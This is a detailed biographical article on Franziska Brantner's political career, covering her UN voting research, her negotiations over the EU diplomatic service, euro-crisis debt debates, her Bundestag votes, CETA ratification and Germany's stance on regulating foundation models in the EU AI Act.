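# Franziska Brantner's political career

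## Studies and work before elected office

Franziska Brantner, born on 24 August 1979 in Lörrach, in the far south-west of Germany, co-chairs the German Green party, Alliance 90/The Greens, with Felix Banaszak. The party elected them on 16 November 2024 and re-elected them on 5 December 2026. Brantner sat in the European Parliament from July 2009 to September 2013 and has sat in the Bundestag, the German parliament, since October 2013. From December 2021 to May 2025 she was also a parliamentary state secretary at the Economy Ministry under Robert Habeck.

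Brantner's first career was in foreign policy research, mostly about the United Nations. She finished her doctorate and continued publishing studies of UN votes while she was a member of the European Parliament.

### How the offices work

The Greens have two co-chairs, at least one of whom must be a woman. Delegates to the party congress (Bundesdelegiertenkonferenz) elect them for two-year terms and also vote on policy. By custom, each of the party's two main wings, the pragmatic Realos and the left, usually supplies one co-chair. Brantner is a Realo, and Banaszak is from the left.

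Voters in a Bundestag election have two votes, one for a candidate in their district and one for a party's list in their state. The list vote determines each party's share of the seats. A candidate can enter parliament by winning a district (a constituency seat) or by ranking high enough on the party's list (a list seat), and has the same rights either way. Brantner writes on her website that she entered the Bundestag in 2013 for her constituency, Heidelberg, but she came in on the list that year and did not win the district until 2021. Since 2025 she has again held a list seat.

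A parliamentary state secretary is a member of the Bundestag who supports a federal minister and speaks for the ministry, especially in parliament, but has no seat in the cabinet. Brantner held this post in the traffic-light coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats that Olaf Scholz formed in December 2021.

### Freiburg, Paris, New York, Mannheim

Brantner grew up in Neuenburg am Rhein, a small town on the French border, and finished school at the bilingual Franco-German Gymnasium in Freiburg. She says her experiences in the border triangle, where Germany, France and Switzerland meet, made her "a convinced European at an early stage". She went to Sciences Po in Paris and then to Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs in New York, where she graduated in 2004. A CV published by the OECD for one of its events lists a Sciences Po diploma and a Columbia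 Master of International Affairs. She studied political science and economics, according to a short biography published by the Governance Platform, a Berlin organisation.

Brantner earned a doctorate in social sciences from the University of Mannheim, writing on the UN's capacity for reform. Reform is difficult partly because an amendment to the UN Charter needs the votes of two thirds of the member states and then ratification by two thirds of them, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Any of the five can therefore block a change that would reduce its own power.

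Brantner worked as a research associate in Mannheim under the political scientist Thomas König and taught international politics there. The University of Mannheim lists her among the external doctoral candidates and former colleagues of König's chair. She defended her doctoral thesis in 2010, a year after her election to the European Parliament.

### Jobs at the edge of the UN

Brantner first worked abroad in the Tel Aviv and Washington offices of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, the political foundation close to the Greens. She then studied in Paris.

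Brantner's UN work began in 2000, when governments met in New York to review their progress on the commitments they had made at the 1995 Beijing conference on women. From then until 2005 she was vice president of the youth caucus at the UN Commission on the Status of Women, the intergovernmental body on women's rights. Members of such caucuses cannot vote, but they follow the negotiations and try to persuade the voting delegations. She also worked as a consultant for UNIFEM, then the UN's development fund for women.

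In 2006 and 2007 Brantner was a research associate at the European Studies Centre of St Antony's College, Oxford. She then worked in Brussels for the Bertelsmann Foundation, a large German policy foundation, on European foreign policy and Europe's response to the banking crisis.

In 2008, Brantner coordinated a project in Brussels to draw up a European plan for carrying out UN Security Council Resolution 1325. She worked with France, which held the presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of that year. The resolution, adopted in 2000, calls on states to bring women into peace negotiations and to protect women and girls in armed conflict. It has no enforcement mechanism, so its effect depends on what governments choose to do.

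### Counting Europe's votes

Brantner's most easily checked work from these years is a series of studies for the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank that opened in October 2007. The former foreign minister Joschka Fischer, a prominent Green, co-chaired its council, and Cem Özdemir, then leader of the Greens, was a member. Brantner wrote the studies with Richard Gowan, a UN specialist at ECFR and New York University. Only the first study, from September 2008, predates her election.

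*A Global Force for Human Rights?*, which Brantner wrote with Gowan, argued that the EU had learned to vote as a bloc at the UN but was still losing. It reported that support for EU positions on human rights in the General Assembly fell from 72% in the 1997–98 session to 48% in 2006–07, then rose to 55% in 2007–08. Support for China's positions had risen from under 50% in the later 1990s to 74%.

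The percentages come from a formula that the US State Department uses to measure support for American positions. Gowan and Brantner took the resolutions from the Assembly's Third Committee, which handles social, humanitarian and cultural affairs, and kept those on which EU members all voted yes or all voted no. They then calculated the share of other states' votes that matched the EU's, counting an abstention or absence as half a vote against. They excluded resolutions that passed without a vote.

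In *Methodology and Resources*, Gowan and Christoph Mikulaschek set out a second formula for sorting individual countries into friends and opponents. Mikulaschek, of the International Peace Institute, designed the database. A state earned two points each time it voted with the EU, one if it abstained or stayed away, and none if it voted the other way. When the EU abstained, a state got two points for abstaining too and one for anything else. Its percentage was its total divided by the highest total it could have reached.

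If votes on which the EU abstained are excluded, a state that votes with the EU *A* times, abstains or stays away *B* times and votes against it *C* times scores (2*A* + *B*) / 2(*A* + *B* + *C*). This is below 50% exactly when the state has voted against the EU more often than with it. Such a state may still have opposed the EU rarely. For example, one vote with the EU, two against and seven abstentions give 45%.

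The studies divide all states at or below the halfway line into "swing voters" and, for the lowest scores, an "Axis of Sovereignty". Together, these two groups make up the states mostly opposed to the EU.

| Session | Support for the EU | China | Russia | US | States mostly opposed to the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–08 | 55% | 74% | 76% | 30% | 104 (over 2006–08) |
| 2008–09 | 52% | 67% | 70% | 23% | 117 |
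| 2009–10 | 42% | 69% | 69% | 40% | 127 |

Gowan and Brantner (2009), in *The EU and Human Rights at the UN*, counted 77 swing voters and 40 states in the hostile group. These make up the 117 of the UN's 192 members that the think tank ECFR said "typically vote against the EU" when it announced the review in *The EU and human rights at the UN* (2009). For the following year, Gowan and Brantner (2010), in *The EU and Human Rights at the UN*, counted 93 and 34, a total of 127. The printed lists name only 33 states under the hostile group's heading of 34, and they put the Democratic Republic of Congo in both groups. The total still fits, because the EU's 27 members and the 38 states that usually sided with them account for the other 65.

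The fall from 52% to 42% in that last year probably overstates how much the EU's position had worsened. Under George W. Bush, the United States had often voted alone, or nearly alone, against resolutions that almost everyone else supported, such as those on the rights of the child, which gave the EU easy wins. Gowan and Brantner had already warned in the 2008 study that without such votes the EU's support was as low as 40%. Barack Obama's administration dropped some of this opposition, which they wrote "stripped away the EU's artificially-inflated level of support". On the harder votes alone, the EU may have stood about where it had two years before. It gained a little on some of them, such as the yearly resolution on human rights in Iran, which went from 69 votes in favour to 74.

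The longer decline is harder to explain away. In 1997–98 the US scored 77%, higher than the EU's 72%, so it can't have been giving the Europeans many easy wins then. The EU's score fell to 55% over the next ten years, even though that later figure was inflated.

Two features of the method call for more caution about the counts of states. Only 15 human rights resolutions came to a vote in 2009–10, so a single switch from yes to no could move a country by about seven percentage points, enough to cross the halfway line. The score also excluded resolutions passed by consensus, so it missed the most successful diplomacy, which left nobody to object.

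Others saw the same pattern in the UN's 47-member Human Rights Council in Geneva, where the EU was losing more than half the votes. In *The European Union at the Human Rights Council*, Smith (2010) found that EU member states acted more cohesively there than in earlier UN human rights bodies. She described the result in her subtitle as "speaking with one voice but having little influence".

Gowan and Brantner put part of the blame on the EU. Its diplomats held about 1,000 coordination meetings a year in New York, and Gowan and Brantner thought they spent too much of their effort on one another instead of on other countries. They thought a closer alliance with Washington would be useful but insufficient, and would risk setting the West against the rest. They rejected a league of democracies because the voting data showed that many large democracies, including India and South Africa, would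 not follow a European lead. The remaining option was what they called a "big tent", in which broad coalitions would shift from issue to issue and isolate the most uncompromising defenders of sovereignty.

The practical proposals included two or three EU human rights envoys to the UN system, a standing group with African, Caribbean and Pacific states, and a yearly report that would let parliaments in Europe debate how their governments voted. A year later Gowan and Brantner saw no decisive change in the EU's approach, but they listed some small steps. The European Commission had promised aid to help countries keep the human rights commitments they made at the UN, and was moving towards funding non-governmental organisations that monitor such commitments, both of which the first study had recommended. The Commission had also created a post in Geneva to liaise with the Human Rights Council,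 and the European Parliament had passed a resolution calling for a stronger European role there.

By 2010 Gowan and Brantner had turned to the subject of Brantner's thesis. They thought technical repairs to the human rights bodies would probably fail because the states winning there had little reason to give up their advantage. They argued that enlarging the Security Council might give rising powers such as Brazil a reason to moderate their positions. They called this a gamble and conceded that a larger Security Council might just become a more powerful version of the Human Rights Council. They were also impatient with the EU's concern for its formal standing in New York, and *Navel gazing won't help at the UN* told EU diplomats to work on actual crises through the UN instead. Their series continued in 2011 with *The EU and Human Rights at the UN*, a review built around Côte d'Ivoire, Libya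 and Syria.

### Party work up to 2009

Brantner was active in the Greens before she became a researcher. She joined the party's youth organisation in 1996, while still at school, and later held board posts in Baden-Württemberg, her home state, and at federal level. In Paris she founded a Green group at Sciences Po and helped organise the first "European Students Convent" in 2001 and 2002.

Brantner's later party work drew on her professional experience. She sat on the Greens' commission on peace and security, joined the Böll Foundation's general assembly, and co-wrote the party's manifesto for the European election of June 2009, in which she also stood. The Greens ran a single national list, so candidates needed a good place on it, not a district of their own. Brantner, then 29, won one of the party's 14 seats. Within a year she was negotiating for her group over the EU's new diplomatic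 service.

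## Parliamentary work in Brussels and Berlin, 2009–2021

Brantner took her seat in the European Parliament on 14 July 2009 and joined the Greens/EFA group, an alliance of Greens and regionalist parties. She coordinated the group's work on the foreign affairs committee and shared the job of foreign affairs spokesperson with the Austrian Ulrike Lunacek. She was also a substitute member of the budgets committee, the women's rights committee and the security and defence subcommittee.

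The Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in December 2009, provided for the European External Action Service (EEAS), a diplomatic corps of officials from the European Commission and the Council (where national governments meet) and diplomats on loan from the member states. Catherine Ashton, the EU's new High Representative for foreign policy and a vice-president of the Commission, had to design it. Brantner became her parliamentary group's chief negotiator on the service.

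### Parliament's leverage over the EEAS

Ashton would propose the decision founding the European External Action Service (EEAS), and the governments would adopt it in the Council with the Commission's consent. Parliament could only give an opinion. But the service also needed changes to the EU's staff rules, financial rules and 2010 budget, and Parliament could block all three. In April 2010 MEPs on the constitutional affairs committee tied their approval of the staff and financial rules to their other demands, as Agence Europe reported in *Parliamentarians repeat EEAS expectations* (2010). Ramón Jáuregui Atondo, a Socialist MEP, wrote in the Elcano Royal Institute's *The European Parliament* that Parliament's leverage turned the consultation into "a de facto co-decision process".

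After Ashton's confirmation hearing, Brantner and Lunacek complained in Greens/EFA's *Ashton hearing* that "we're buying a pig in a poke". Ashton invited no MEPs to join the group planning the European External Action Service (EEAS), and Brantner joined the Friends of the EEAS, an unofficial pressure group formed partly because Ashton was sharing so little information.

Above all, MEPs wanted the service attached to the Commission. Parliament already controlled the Commission's budget and voted each year on its accounts, so the same checks would have covered the diplomats. Some governments resisted because they feared losing control of foreign policy, which they decide among themselves by unanimity. MEPs also wanted at least half the staff to come from the Commission, hearings for senior appointees, better access to classified documents, and political deputies who could stand in for Ashton.

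Parliament's lead negotiators were the German conservative Elmar Brok, the Belgian liberal Guy Verhofstadt and the Italian Socialist Roberto Gualtieri (Weiss 2010, *From Global Payer to Global Player*). All three came from larger groups than Brantner's Greens, so Green demands had the best chance where the rest of Parliament took them up.

### The 2010 settlement

The negotiators reached a deal in Madrid on 21 June 2010. Parliament approved it on 8 July by 549 votes to 78, with 17 abstentions, and passed the staff, financial and budget measures on 20 October. The service opened on 1 December.

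| Issue | What Parliament or the Greens wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | A place within the Commission's budget | A separate section for running costs, under Parliament's full control; money for operations stays in the Commission's budget |
| Staff | At least half from the Commission | At least 60% EU officials and about a third national diplomats |
| Development aid | Commission control | Joint planning, with the final word for the Commission |
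| Human rights | A strong structure | A department in Brussels and a contact point in each EU delegation |
| Crisis management | One department, from prevention to reconstruction | An "appropriate structure", with Council and Commission units still separate |
| Stand-ins for Ashton | Permanent political deputies | Commissioners, or the foreign minister of the country holding the Council presidency |
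| Civil society | A contact point in each delegation | Not adopted |

Brantner fought hardest over crisis management. She wanted to merge the Council's and the Commission's separate crisis management units on equal terms in a department that would put prevention and mediation first, but France resisted. In *Europe’s New Diplomats*, Brantner (2010) called Ashton's original proposal "ghost-written by Paris" and said it risked leaving crisis management to governments and soldiers. In Greens/EFA's *European External Action Service* (2010), she also blamed Berlin, accusing Angela Merkel and the foreign minister, Guido Westerwelle, of apathy.

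Brantner did not get the merger she wanted. Under the deal, the Council's and the Commission's units stayed separate but equal. Some governments had wanted to keep the Council's units independent and put the Commission's staff under them, which she called "the worst possible scenario" in an interview, European Alternatives' *Franziska Brantner*.

MEPs also reduced the powers of the secretary-general. Ashton's draft would have let this official control the service's money and planning and represent it abroad. Brantner said she would rather have had that job than Ashton's. The final version gave the secretary-general mainly administrative duties within a wider management team.

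The negotiators disagreed about whether the arrangement for who would stand in for Ashton was a success. Brok thought it was, because commissioners would represent her wherever the Commission had most of the responsibility. Brantner considered it a defeat because the foreign minister of the country holding the rotating presidency would stand in for Ashton on other matters, and Brantner had thought the Lisbon Treaty had removed the presidency from foreign policy.

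Brantner gave her group much of the credit for the human rights structure, which Ashton had left out of her proposal. Green pressure may well have mattered, but Parliament's early demands had already included a directorate with human rights in its remit. The Greens' influence is clearer on recruitment. Before the September 2010 appointments, only seven of the EU's 135 ambassadors were women. Ashton had proposed only taking gender balance into account, but the final rules required the service to ensure it, and she promised to remove barriers to women's careers. Although only two of the 135 came from Eastern Europe, Brantner opposed national quotas and instead supported measures to encourage applicants.

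Parliament gained real control over spending. Large civilian missions, such as those in Kosovo and Afghanistan, got their own budget lines, so MEPs could see and vote on the money for each. Parliament's gain on appointments was smaller than Brantner suggested. She wrote that new EU ambassadors would have to attend a hearing in Parliament before taking up their posts, but Jáuregui specified that this covered only postings Parliament considered strategically important.

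By October Brantner was worried about how Ashton would carry out the deal. The draft budgets provided for 118 new posts, about 20 of them for deputy ambassadors and none for conflict prevention or crisis management. In Greens/EFA's *External Action Service* (2010) she said Europe needed mediators, not "an old-boys' club whose members hang out smoking cigars at glamorous receptions". She also objected that the draft 2011 budget would in effect hand the EU's main crisis fund to military officers on loan from national governments. At the Greens' initiative, Parliament froze part of the service's crisis management money until Ashton brought the budget into line with her promises.

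Governments still decided EU foreign policy, and they had to agree unanimously. Brantner thought ending the unanimity rule might matter even more than giving Parliament further powers. Weiss, of the Bertelsmann Foundation, was more pessimistic and thought a genuine common foreign policy had moved further away.

### A fund for crises

Brantner was the European Parliament's rapporteur on the Instrument for Stability, a crisis fund worth about €200 million a year. A rapporteur drafts Parliament's position on a bill and steers it through committee, so she had more direct influence over the fund than she had in the talks on the European External Action Service (EEAS).

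The Commission had proposed limited changes in April 2009. It wanted to bring the fund's rules on small arms into line with a court judgment, and to raise the maximum share of the fund for addressing threats such as trafficking and attacks on infrastructure from 7% to 10%. The foreign affairs committee adopted Brantner's report that November. According to the European Parliament's *External actions*, the report added long-term support for civil society, including women's participation in politics and independent media. It also raised the maximum share for work before and after crises from 5% to 10%.

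Parliament later amended the bill to let itself block the Commission's multi-year spending plans for the fund. It adopted the whole package on 21 October 2010 by 564 votes to 41, with 6 abstentions. The bill never became law, and the Commission withdrew it as obsolete in May 2014, according to *2009/0058(COD) External actions* on Parltrack, a site that tracks EU legislation.

By then a new fund had replaced the old one, with €2.34 billion for 2014–2020. Brantner had been the first rapporteur on the law creating it too, but Reinhard Bütikofer, another German Green, took over and completed it after she left for Berlin. The new law reserved at least 9% of the money for conflict prevention, peace-building and crisis preparation, as Parltrack's *2011/0413(COD) Instrument contributing to stability and peace (2014-2020)* shows. This was stronger in one respect than the maximum Brantner had sought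 in 2009, because it obliged the Commission to spend the money. The law also covered support for UN resolutions on women, peace and security, the subject of her 2008 project in Brussels. Bütikofer and the Council both shaped the final text, so it is hard to say how much of it was hers.

Brantner wrote one other report as an MEP, a proposed recommendation to the Council on the "Responsibility to Protect". Under this UN principle, a state must protect people from genocide and other mass atrocities, and other states should act if it fails.

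### Shared liability in the euro crisis

In 2010 Brantner supported the Spinelli Group, which campaigned for closer European integration. She argued for solidarity and shared liability among the euro countries in "Because we are not honest" (title translated), an article published in the weekly *Die Zeit* on 2 August 2012.

Heavily indebted governments were paying high interest because investors feared they would default. If all euro countries guaranteed a debt together, investors would accept lower interest, but the stronger countries would have to pay if a weaker one could not. The Greens backed a debt redemption pact, an idea from the German government's Council of Economic Experts. *Für einen solidarischen Weg aus der Krise* (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen, 2012), by the party's parliamentary leaders, argued for combining joint liability with a strict path for reducing debt.

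Many economists objected that German taxpayers would end up paying for other people's risks. HWWI's *Bankenunion* (2012) describes a July 2012 open letter in which a group of German-speaking economists accused Merkel of crossing a red line by accepting collective liability for bank debts. The letter came before Brantner's article and dealt with banks, but its argument also applies to government debt. The redemption pact only partly answered this objection, because its strict repayment path would limit the risk only if governments kept to it after others had guaranteed their debts.

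Müller-Franken (2012), in *Eurobonds Deutschlands Haftung für die Schulden Europas*, considered it more than doubtful that joint bonds complied with EU law. Brantner and Sven Giegold, a fellow Green MEP, published a legal study of proposals for reforming the euro. The lawyer Repasi, in *Studie zur rechtlichen Machbarkeit von Reformperspektiven*, examined joint bonds, a redemption fund, banking supervision, a financial transaction tax and a European minimum wage. He concluded that many of the proposals, including a single banking supervisor, were possible under the existing treaties.

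### Family policy, crisis prevention and asylum

Brantner moved to the Bundestag in October 2013. The Greens were in opposition there until December 2021, so she could question ministers and propose alternatives but lacked a majority to pass them.

Her first brief was children and family policy, a change from foreign policy. She was the Green group's spokesperson on the subject from December 2013 to September 2017, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Dr. Franziska Brantner*, and she sat on the family committee. She continued to work on foreign policy as a deputy member of the foreign affairs and EU committees. From March 2014 she also chaired the subcommittee on civilian crisis prevention, a subject close to that of the department she had wanted in the EEAS. But a Bundestag subcommittee only prepares work for its parent committee, and she had no equivalent of the budget powers that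 MEPs had used against Ashton.

In December 2015, after large numbers of refugees arrived in Europe, Brantner published a paper on asylum policy with fellow Green Bundestag members Luise Amtsberg, Annalena Baerbock, Manuel Sarrazin and Wolfgang Strengmann-Kuhn. They criticised their party's failings on the issue and called for the European Commission to have a larger role in managing the intake of refugees. They also wanted a clearer mandate for Frontex, the EU's border agency, and EU-run facilities for asylum seekers in their countries of origin.

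The last proposal was the most delicate for Greens because such facilities could spare people a dangerous journey, but governments could also use them to keep applicants out of Europe. Brantner knew the risk and had criticized the Commission in 2010 for withholding the legal basis of its talks with Libya. She had heard there that the EU was making "pretty dirty deals" to get rid of refugees.

### Votes on military missions

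German governments need the Bundestag's approval to send armed forces abroad, and members usually vote on each mission again when its mandate expires. Brantner's votes between 2013 and 2018 included these:

| Mission | Led by | Years | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | UN | 2014, 2016, 2018 | For |
| Lebanon | UN | 2014 | For |
| Liberia | UN | 2015 | For |
| South Sudan | UN | 2013, 2014 | Abstained |
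| Darfur | UN and African Union | 2013, 2014 | Abstained |
| Afghanistan | NATO | 2014 | Abstained |
| Central African Republic | EU | 2014 | Abstained |
| Anti-piracy patrols off Somalia | EU | 2014, 2015, 2018 | Abstained |
| Training of Somali forces | EU | 2014, 2016 | Against |

All the missions she supported here were UN operations, but she did not support the UN missions in South Sudan and Darfur. She backed none of the three EU missions, despite her work for a stronger European foreign policy. Her votes did not decide whether troops went, because the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats together had a majority throughout.

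### Europe spokesperson

In February 2018 Brantner returned to European policy, her main subject, as the group's spokesperson. She also became one of the group's parliamentary managers, who organise its daily business in the chamber. From 2019 she was a member of the Franco-German Parliamentary Assembly, a joint body of the two countries' parliaments, and sat on its board.

Her main argument on Europe was again about common debt. During the pandemic, the EU had borrowed on a large scale for the first time to pay for a joint recovery, through a temporary €750 billion fund. In spring 2021, she argued for making such borrowing permanent in a *Pro und Contra* debate with Alexander Graf Lambsdorff of the Free Democrats (Brantner and Lambsdorff 2021). She wanted a standing instrument so that the EU would not have to invent a new one in every crisis, and thought the EU could also borrow for climate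 investment. She added that a large market in safe EU bonds would strengthen the euro as a world currency, and that joint spending would ease the burden on the European Central Bank.

Lambsdorff replied that governments would borrow recklessly if they expected their neighbours to pay. They could finance election promises and put off pension reform, and budget discipline would then break down in one country after another. This is a strong objection to a joint guarantee for national debts, but a weaker one to a fund like the pandemic one, where governments first agree on the total and the purpose. His practical point was harder to answer. He said eurobonds would need a two-thirds majority in the Bundestag and the agreement of every euro country, and neither was in sight.

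### Heidelberg and the coalition talks

In the federal election of September 2021, Brantner won the Heidelberg constituency. Until then the Greens had won only one district in Bundestag elections, in Berlin. That spring she had taken part in the coalition talks between the Greens and the Christian Democrats in Baden-Württemberg, in the working group on European and international affairs. Table.Media's early September profile *Franziska Brantner* (2021) described her as "the Green Party's negotiator".

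After the election, Brantner led the Green team in the working group on Europe during the talks that produced the traffic-light coalition. Udo Bullmann led for the Social Democrats and Nicola Beer for the Free Democrats. In their coalition agreement, the three parties backed a convention to write a European constitution and supported developing the EU into a federal state, in line with Brantner's long-held views. But they described the pandemic fund as limited in time and size, and she did not get a commitment to permanent joint borrowing.

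## State secretary at the Economy Ministry, 2021–2025

Brantner became a parliamentary state secretary on 8 December 2021, the day the traffic-light coalition took office, and stayed until Habeck left the Economy Ministry on 6 May 2025. She was one of three parliamentary state secretaries under Habeck. The ministry's *Organisationsplan* (organisation chart) for September 2022 assigned European policy, foreign trade, and digital and innovation policy to Brantner, industry and small business to Michael Kellner, and energy and climate protection to Stefan Wenzel.

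Brantner was also the government's special representative for the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, an international scheme whose member countries publish what oil, gas and mining companies pay the state. She chaired the supervisory board of Germany Trade and Invest, the federal agency that promotes exports and foreign investment, and sat on the board of SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation.

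### What she could decide

Brantner could speak for Habeck in the Bundestag, in the Bundesrat (the chamber of the state governments) and at cabinet meetings, but she could not cast his cabinet vote. Only another minister could do that for him, according to *Verfahren bei Entscheidungen der Bundesregierung und des Bundessicherheitsrats* (2022), a paper by the Bundestag's research service. She could vote on his behalf in cabinet committees, because those votes have no legal force.

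Senior civil servants called state secretaries normally deputise for the minister inside a ministry. A parliamentary state secretary, such as Brantner, takes on only the tasks the minister assigns. The civil-service state secretaries in Brantner's fields were Udo Philipp and Sven Giegold, her co-publisher on the euro study when both were MEPs. Giegold oversaw European policy and part of foreign trade, and Philipp the rest of foreign trade and all digital policy.

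Brantner was a parliamentary state secretary. A law created the post in 1967, and some people hoped it would become a kind of "school for ministers", according to the Bundestag's *Parlamentarische Staatssekretäre* (2022). How much Brantner could do depended on Habeck, and her decisions can rarely be separated from his.

### The trade agreement with Canada

The coalition's first big trade decision was whether to ratify CETA, the EU's agreement with Canada. Most of the agreement's trade rules had applied provisionally since 2017. However, its rules on protecting investors take effect only once every EU member state has ratified it (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2022).

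The Greens most disliked the investment protection rules in CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada. These rules would let a Canadian company sue a European state before a special tribunal if it thought a new law had unfairly damaged its investment. Many Greens feared such claims would make climate and environmental laws expensive.

The cabinet approved a bill to ratify CETA on 1 July 2022, and the ministry chose to narrow the treaty's investor rules through an interpretive declaration rather than renegotiate it. CETA's tribunals must follow the interpretations of its Joint Committee, which is made up of EU and Canadian representatives. A declaration could, for instance, narrow the meaning of "indirect expropriation", where a state's measures destroy the value of an investor's property without seizing it.

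In August 2022 the ministry and the European Commission agreed on a draft meant to stop investors from undermining necessary climate, energy and health measures or claiming compensation for them. The other member states and Canada still had to accept it. In the ministry's announcement, *Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action and European Commission agree* (2022), Brantner argued for ratification because "Canada is an important partner for free and fair trade". She had told the Bundestag in July that Germany should diversify its trading partners further.

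Bernd Riexinger of the Left Party said in the same debate that the declaration was "worth nothing" and that the Greens had evidently given up their resistance to neoliberal free trade. The trade economist Sabine Stephan argued in a piece published by the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2022), a foundation close to the trade unions, that ratification would not bring Germany and Canada closer in trade, because all of CETA's trade provisions already applied. She also pointed out that American companies with subsidiaries in Canada could use the tribunals.

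Stephan was right about what ratification would change. The only important new rules it could bring into force were the ones the Greens had opposed. It could also make the existing trade rules more secure, since their provisional application might end if a member state definitively refused the treaty, and it would send Canada a friendly signal.

Supporters of CETA also criticized the declaration. An opposition motion in the Bundestag accused the coalition of delaying ratification for the sake of the declaration and of postponing a Christian Democrat ratification bill eleven times in committee. It added that several experts at a hearing on 12 October 2022 had seen no gain in legal certainty from the declaration.

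The Bundestag held the final reading on 1 December 2022. Westphal (2022), in *Rede Wirtschafts- und Handelsabkommen CETA*, compared the long wait to the wait for Christmas. Some in the coalition had reservations. *Persönliche Erklärung zur Ratifikation des Freihandelsabkommens CETA* (2022), a statement on the vote that the Green member Beate Müller-Gemmeke put on her website, welcomed the declaration but called the possibility of investor claims wholly contrary to the political views of the statement's signatories.

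The declaration was still unfinished that day. The government had announced it as a condition for the final reading, according to *CETA Greenwashing* (2023), a critical study by the environmental group Umweltinstitut München, but negotiations on the text continued into 2023. By ratifying first, the coalition gave up its best means of pressing the other governments. The investor rules could not take effect until the remaining member states had also ratified, which reduced the risk.

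Germany went further with the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets energy companies sue states in a similar way. The government decided in November 2022 to leave, and the withdrawal took effect on 20 December 2023. Brantner presented it as bringing trade policy into line with climate policy. However, the treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves. Defenders of a reformed treaty argued that staying in would have ended the protection of old fossil fuel projects after about ten years, though only if enough other members had also accepted the reform.

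### Foundation models and the AI Act

In autumn 2023, Brantner was at the centre of a European dispute over digital policy. The EU AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, regulates AI according to its use. It bans a few uses, sets strict duties for high-risk ones such as choosing job applicants, and leaves most others largely unregulated. This approach works badly for the large models behind systems such as ChatGPT, because their developers can't know all the ways customers will use them.

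Members of the European Parliament therefore proposed separate duties for developers of foundation models. They defined these as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, according to Pinsent Masons' *MEPs' EU AI Act proposals focus on 'foundation models'*. Developers would have had to meet rules on design, development and data before anyone used the model for a particular purpose.

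The German government had not rejected such duties outright, but in a written answer to the Bundestag it asked for requirements on general-purpose AI to be predictable, proportionate and achievable. On 13 October 2023, in the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), Brantner defended the risk-based approach and said she wanted AI "from Europe for Europe and the world". Her party colleague Tabea Rößner called demands for deregulation "anachronistic" in the same debate.

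Four weeks later the talks in Brussels broke down. On 9 November, representatives of some governments objected to any regulation of foundation models (Taylor Wessing, *AI Act at risk*, 2023).

#### The three-country paper

Germany, France and Italy then set out a joint position in a paper quoted by Rinke in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*. They wrote that the AI Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as ...". For foundation models, they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and no "un-tested norms".

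Developers would publish a technical data sheet for each model, with its intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. The code would carry no penalties at first, though governments could add them later if companies broke it. The three governments wanted the same code for large and small developers because they feared that customers would trust small European companies less if only the big American ones had to follow it.

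Reuters described the commitments in the AI agreement between Germany, France and Italy as voluntary but binding on companies that signed up, in a report carried by Euronews as *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on the future of AI regulation* (2023). Brantner said in the report that the proposal could balance the opportunities and risks "in a technological and legal terrain that has not yet been defined". Wissing, the Free Democrat digital minister, said more bluntly, "We need to regulate the applications and not the technology", and linked this to Europe's chances of competing at the top level in AI.

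On 13 December, the Bundestag's digital committee discussed who was behind the German position. Brantner said that the impulse had come from a meeting of the three countries' economy ministers in Rome, which implies that Habeck was involved from the start. When the Christian Democrat Reinhard Brandl asked who had written the paper, she replied, "Well, France, Germany and Italy." According to the minutes, *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023), Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the Justice Ministry added that the paper came from the whole government.

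Later in the session, Brandl told Wissing, the digital minister, that he seemed to have played no part in the AI Act. Wissing disagreed, saying he had personally proposed a code of conduct for AI developers to the G7 countries, partly to prepare for the talks on the Act. The joint paper gives his account some support, because the three governments based their self-regulation on G7 principles. But the Economy and Justice ministries reported to the committee on the negotiations, and Brantner answered most of the questions about foundation models. She was the main public defender of a policy that at least three ministries had shaped.

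#### Who carries the duties

Critics mainly objected that the paper would shift the burden from the companies that build models to the companies that use them. For example, a small firm that built a high-risk tool, such as one for sorting job applications, on top of a large American model would have to show that the tool was safe and fair. But only the model's developer could provide much of the information the firm needed, such as how the model was trained and tested. If the developer had no duty to share this information, the firm would be liable for faults it could not detect.

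Business groups were divided. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, supported the paper because model developers cannot foresee or fully prevent what others do with their models. DIHK, the association of the chambers of commerce, which represent many of the firms that would use the models, wanted a compromise. It argued that developers should not escape responsibility altogether and that the G7 code should not replace transparency requirements for foundation models. Bitkom had a good case against making developers answer for every later use, but its reasoning is weaker as a case against making them share what they know about their own model.

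Others doubted that companies would police themselves. Bareis complained in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* that nobody outside the companies would check whether they kept their promises. On 28 November, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that a weakened or failed Act would be "a historic failure" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Daniel Privitera, head of the Berlin research centre KIRA, told Visser (*AI Act*, 2023) that letting American developers write their own rules would harm Europe. He proposed strict rules only for the strongest models.

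#### The December deal

Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 8 December 2023, after a negotiating session that the chair of the digital committee said lasted 38 hours. The agreement was close to what Privitera had suggested.

| | Joint paper, November 2023 | AI Act as agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Codes of conduct | Legal duties, with codes of practice as a way to meet them |
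| Models covered | All foundation models, on the same terms | All general-purpose models, with stricter duties for those posing "systemic risk" |
| Information | Public data sheets | Technical documentation, including information for firms that build on the model |
| Penalties | None at first | Fines |
| Supervision | A European body | The Commission's AI Office |

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Brantner told the committee that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were reportedly above that threshold. The Social Democrat Parsa Marvi worried that a threshold based on computing power would miss smaller models that many people use. Brantner replied that regulators could also consider the number of users and could update the criteria without reopening the whole law.

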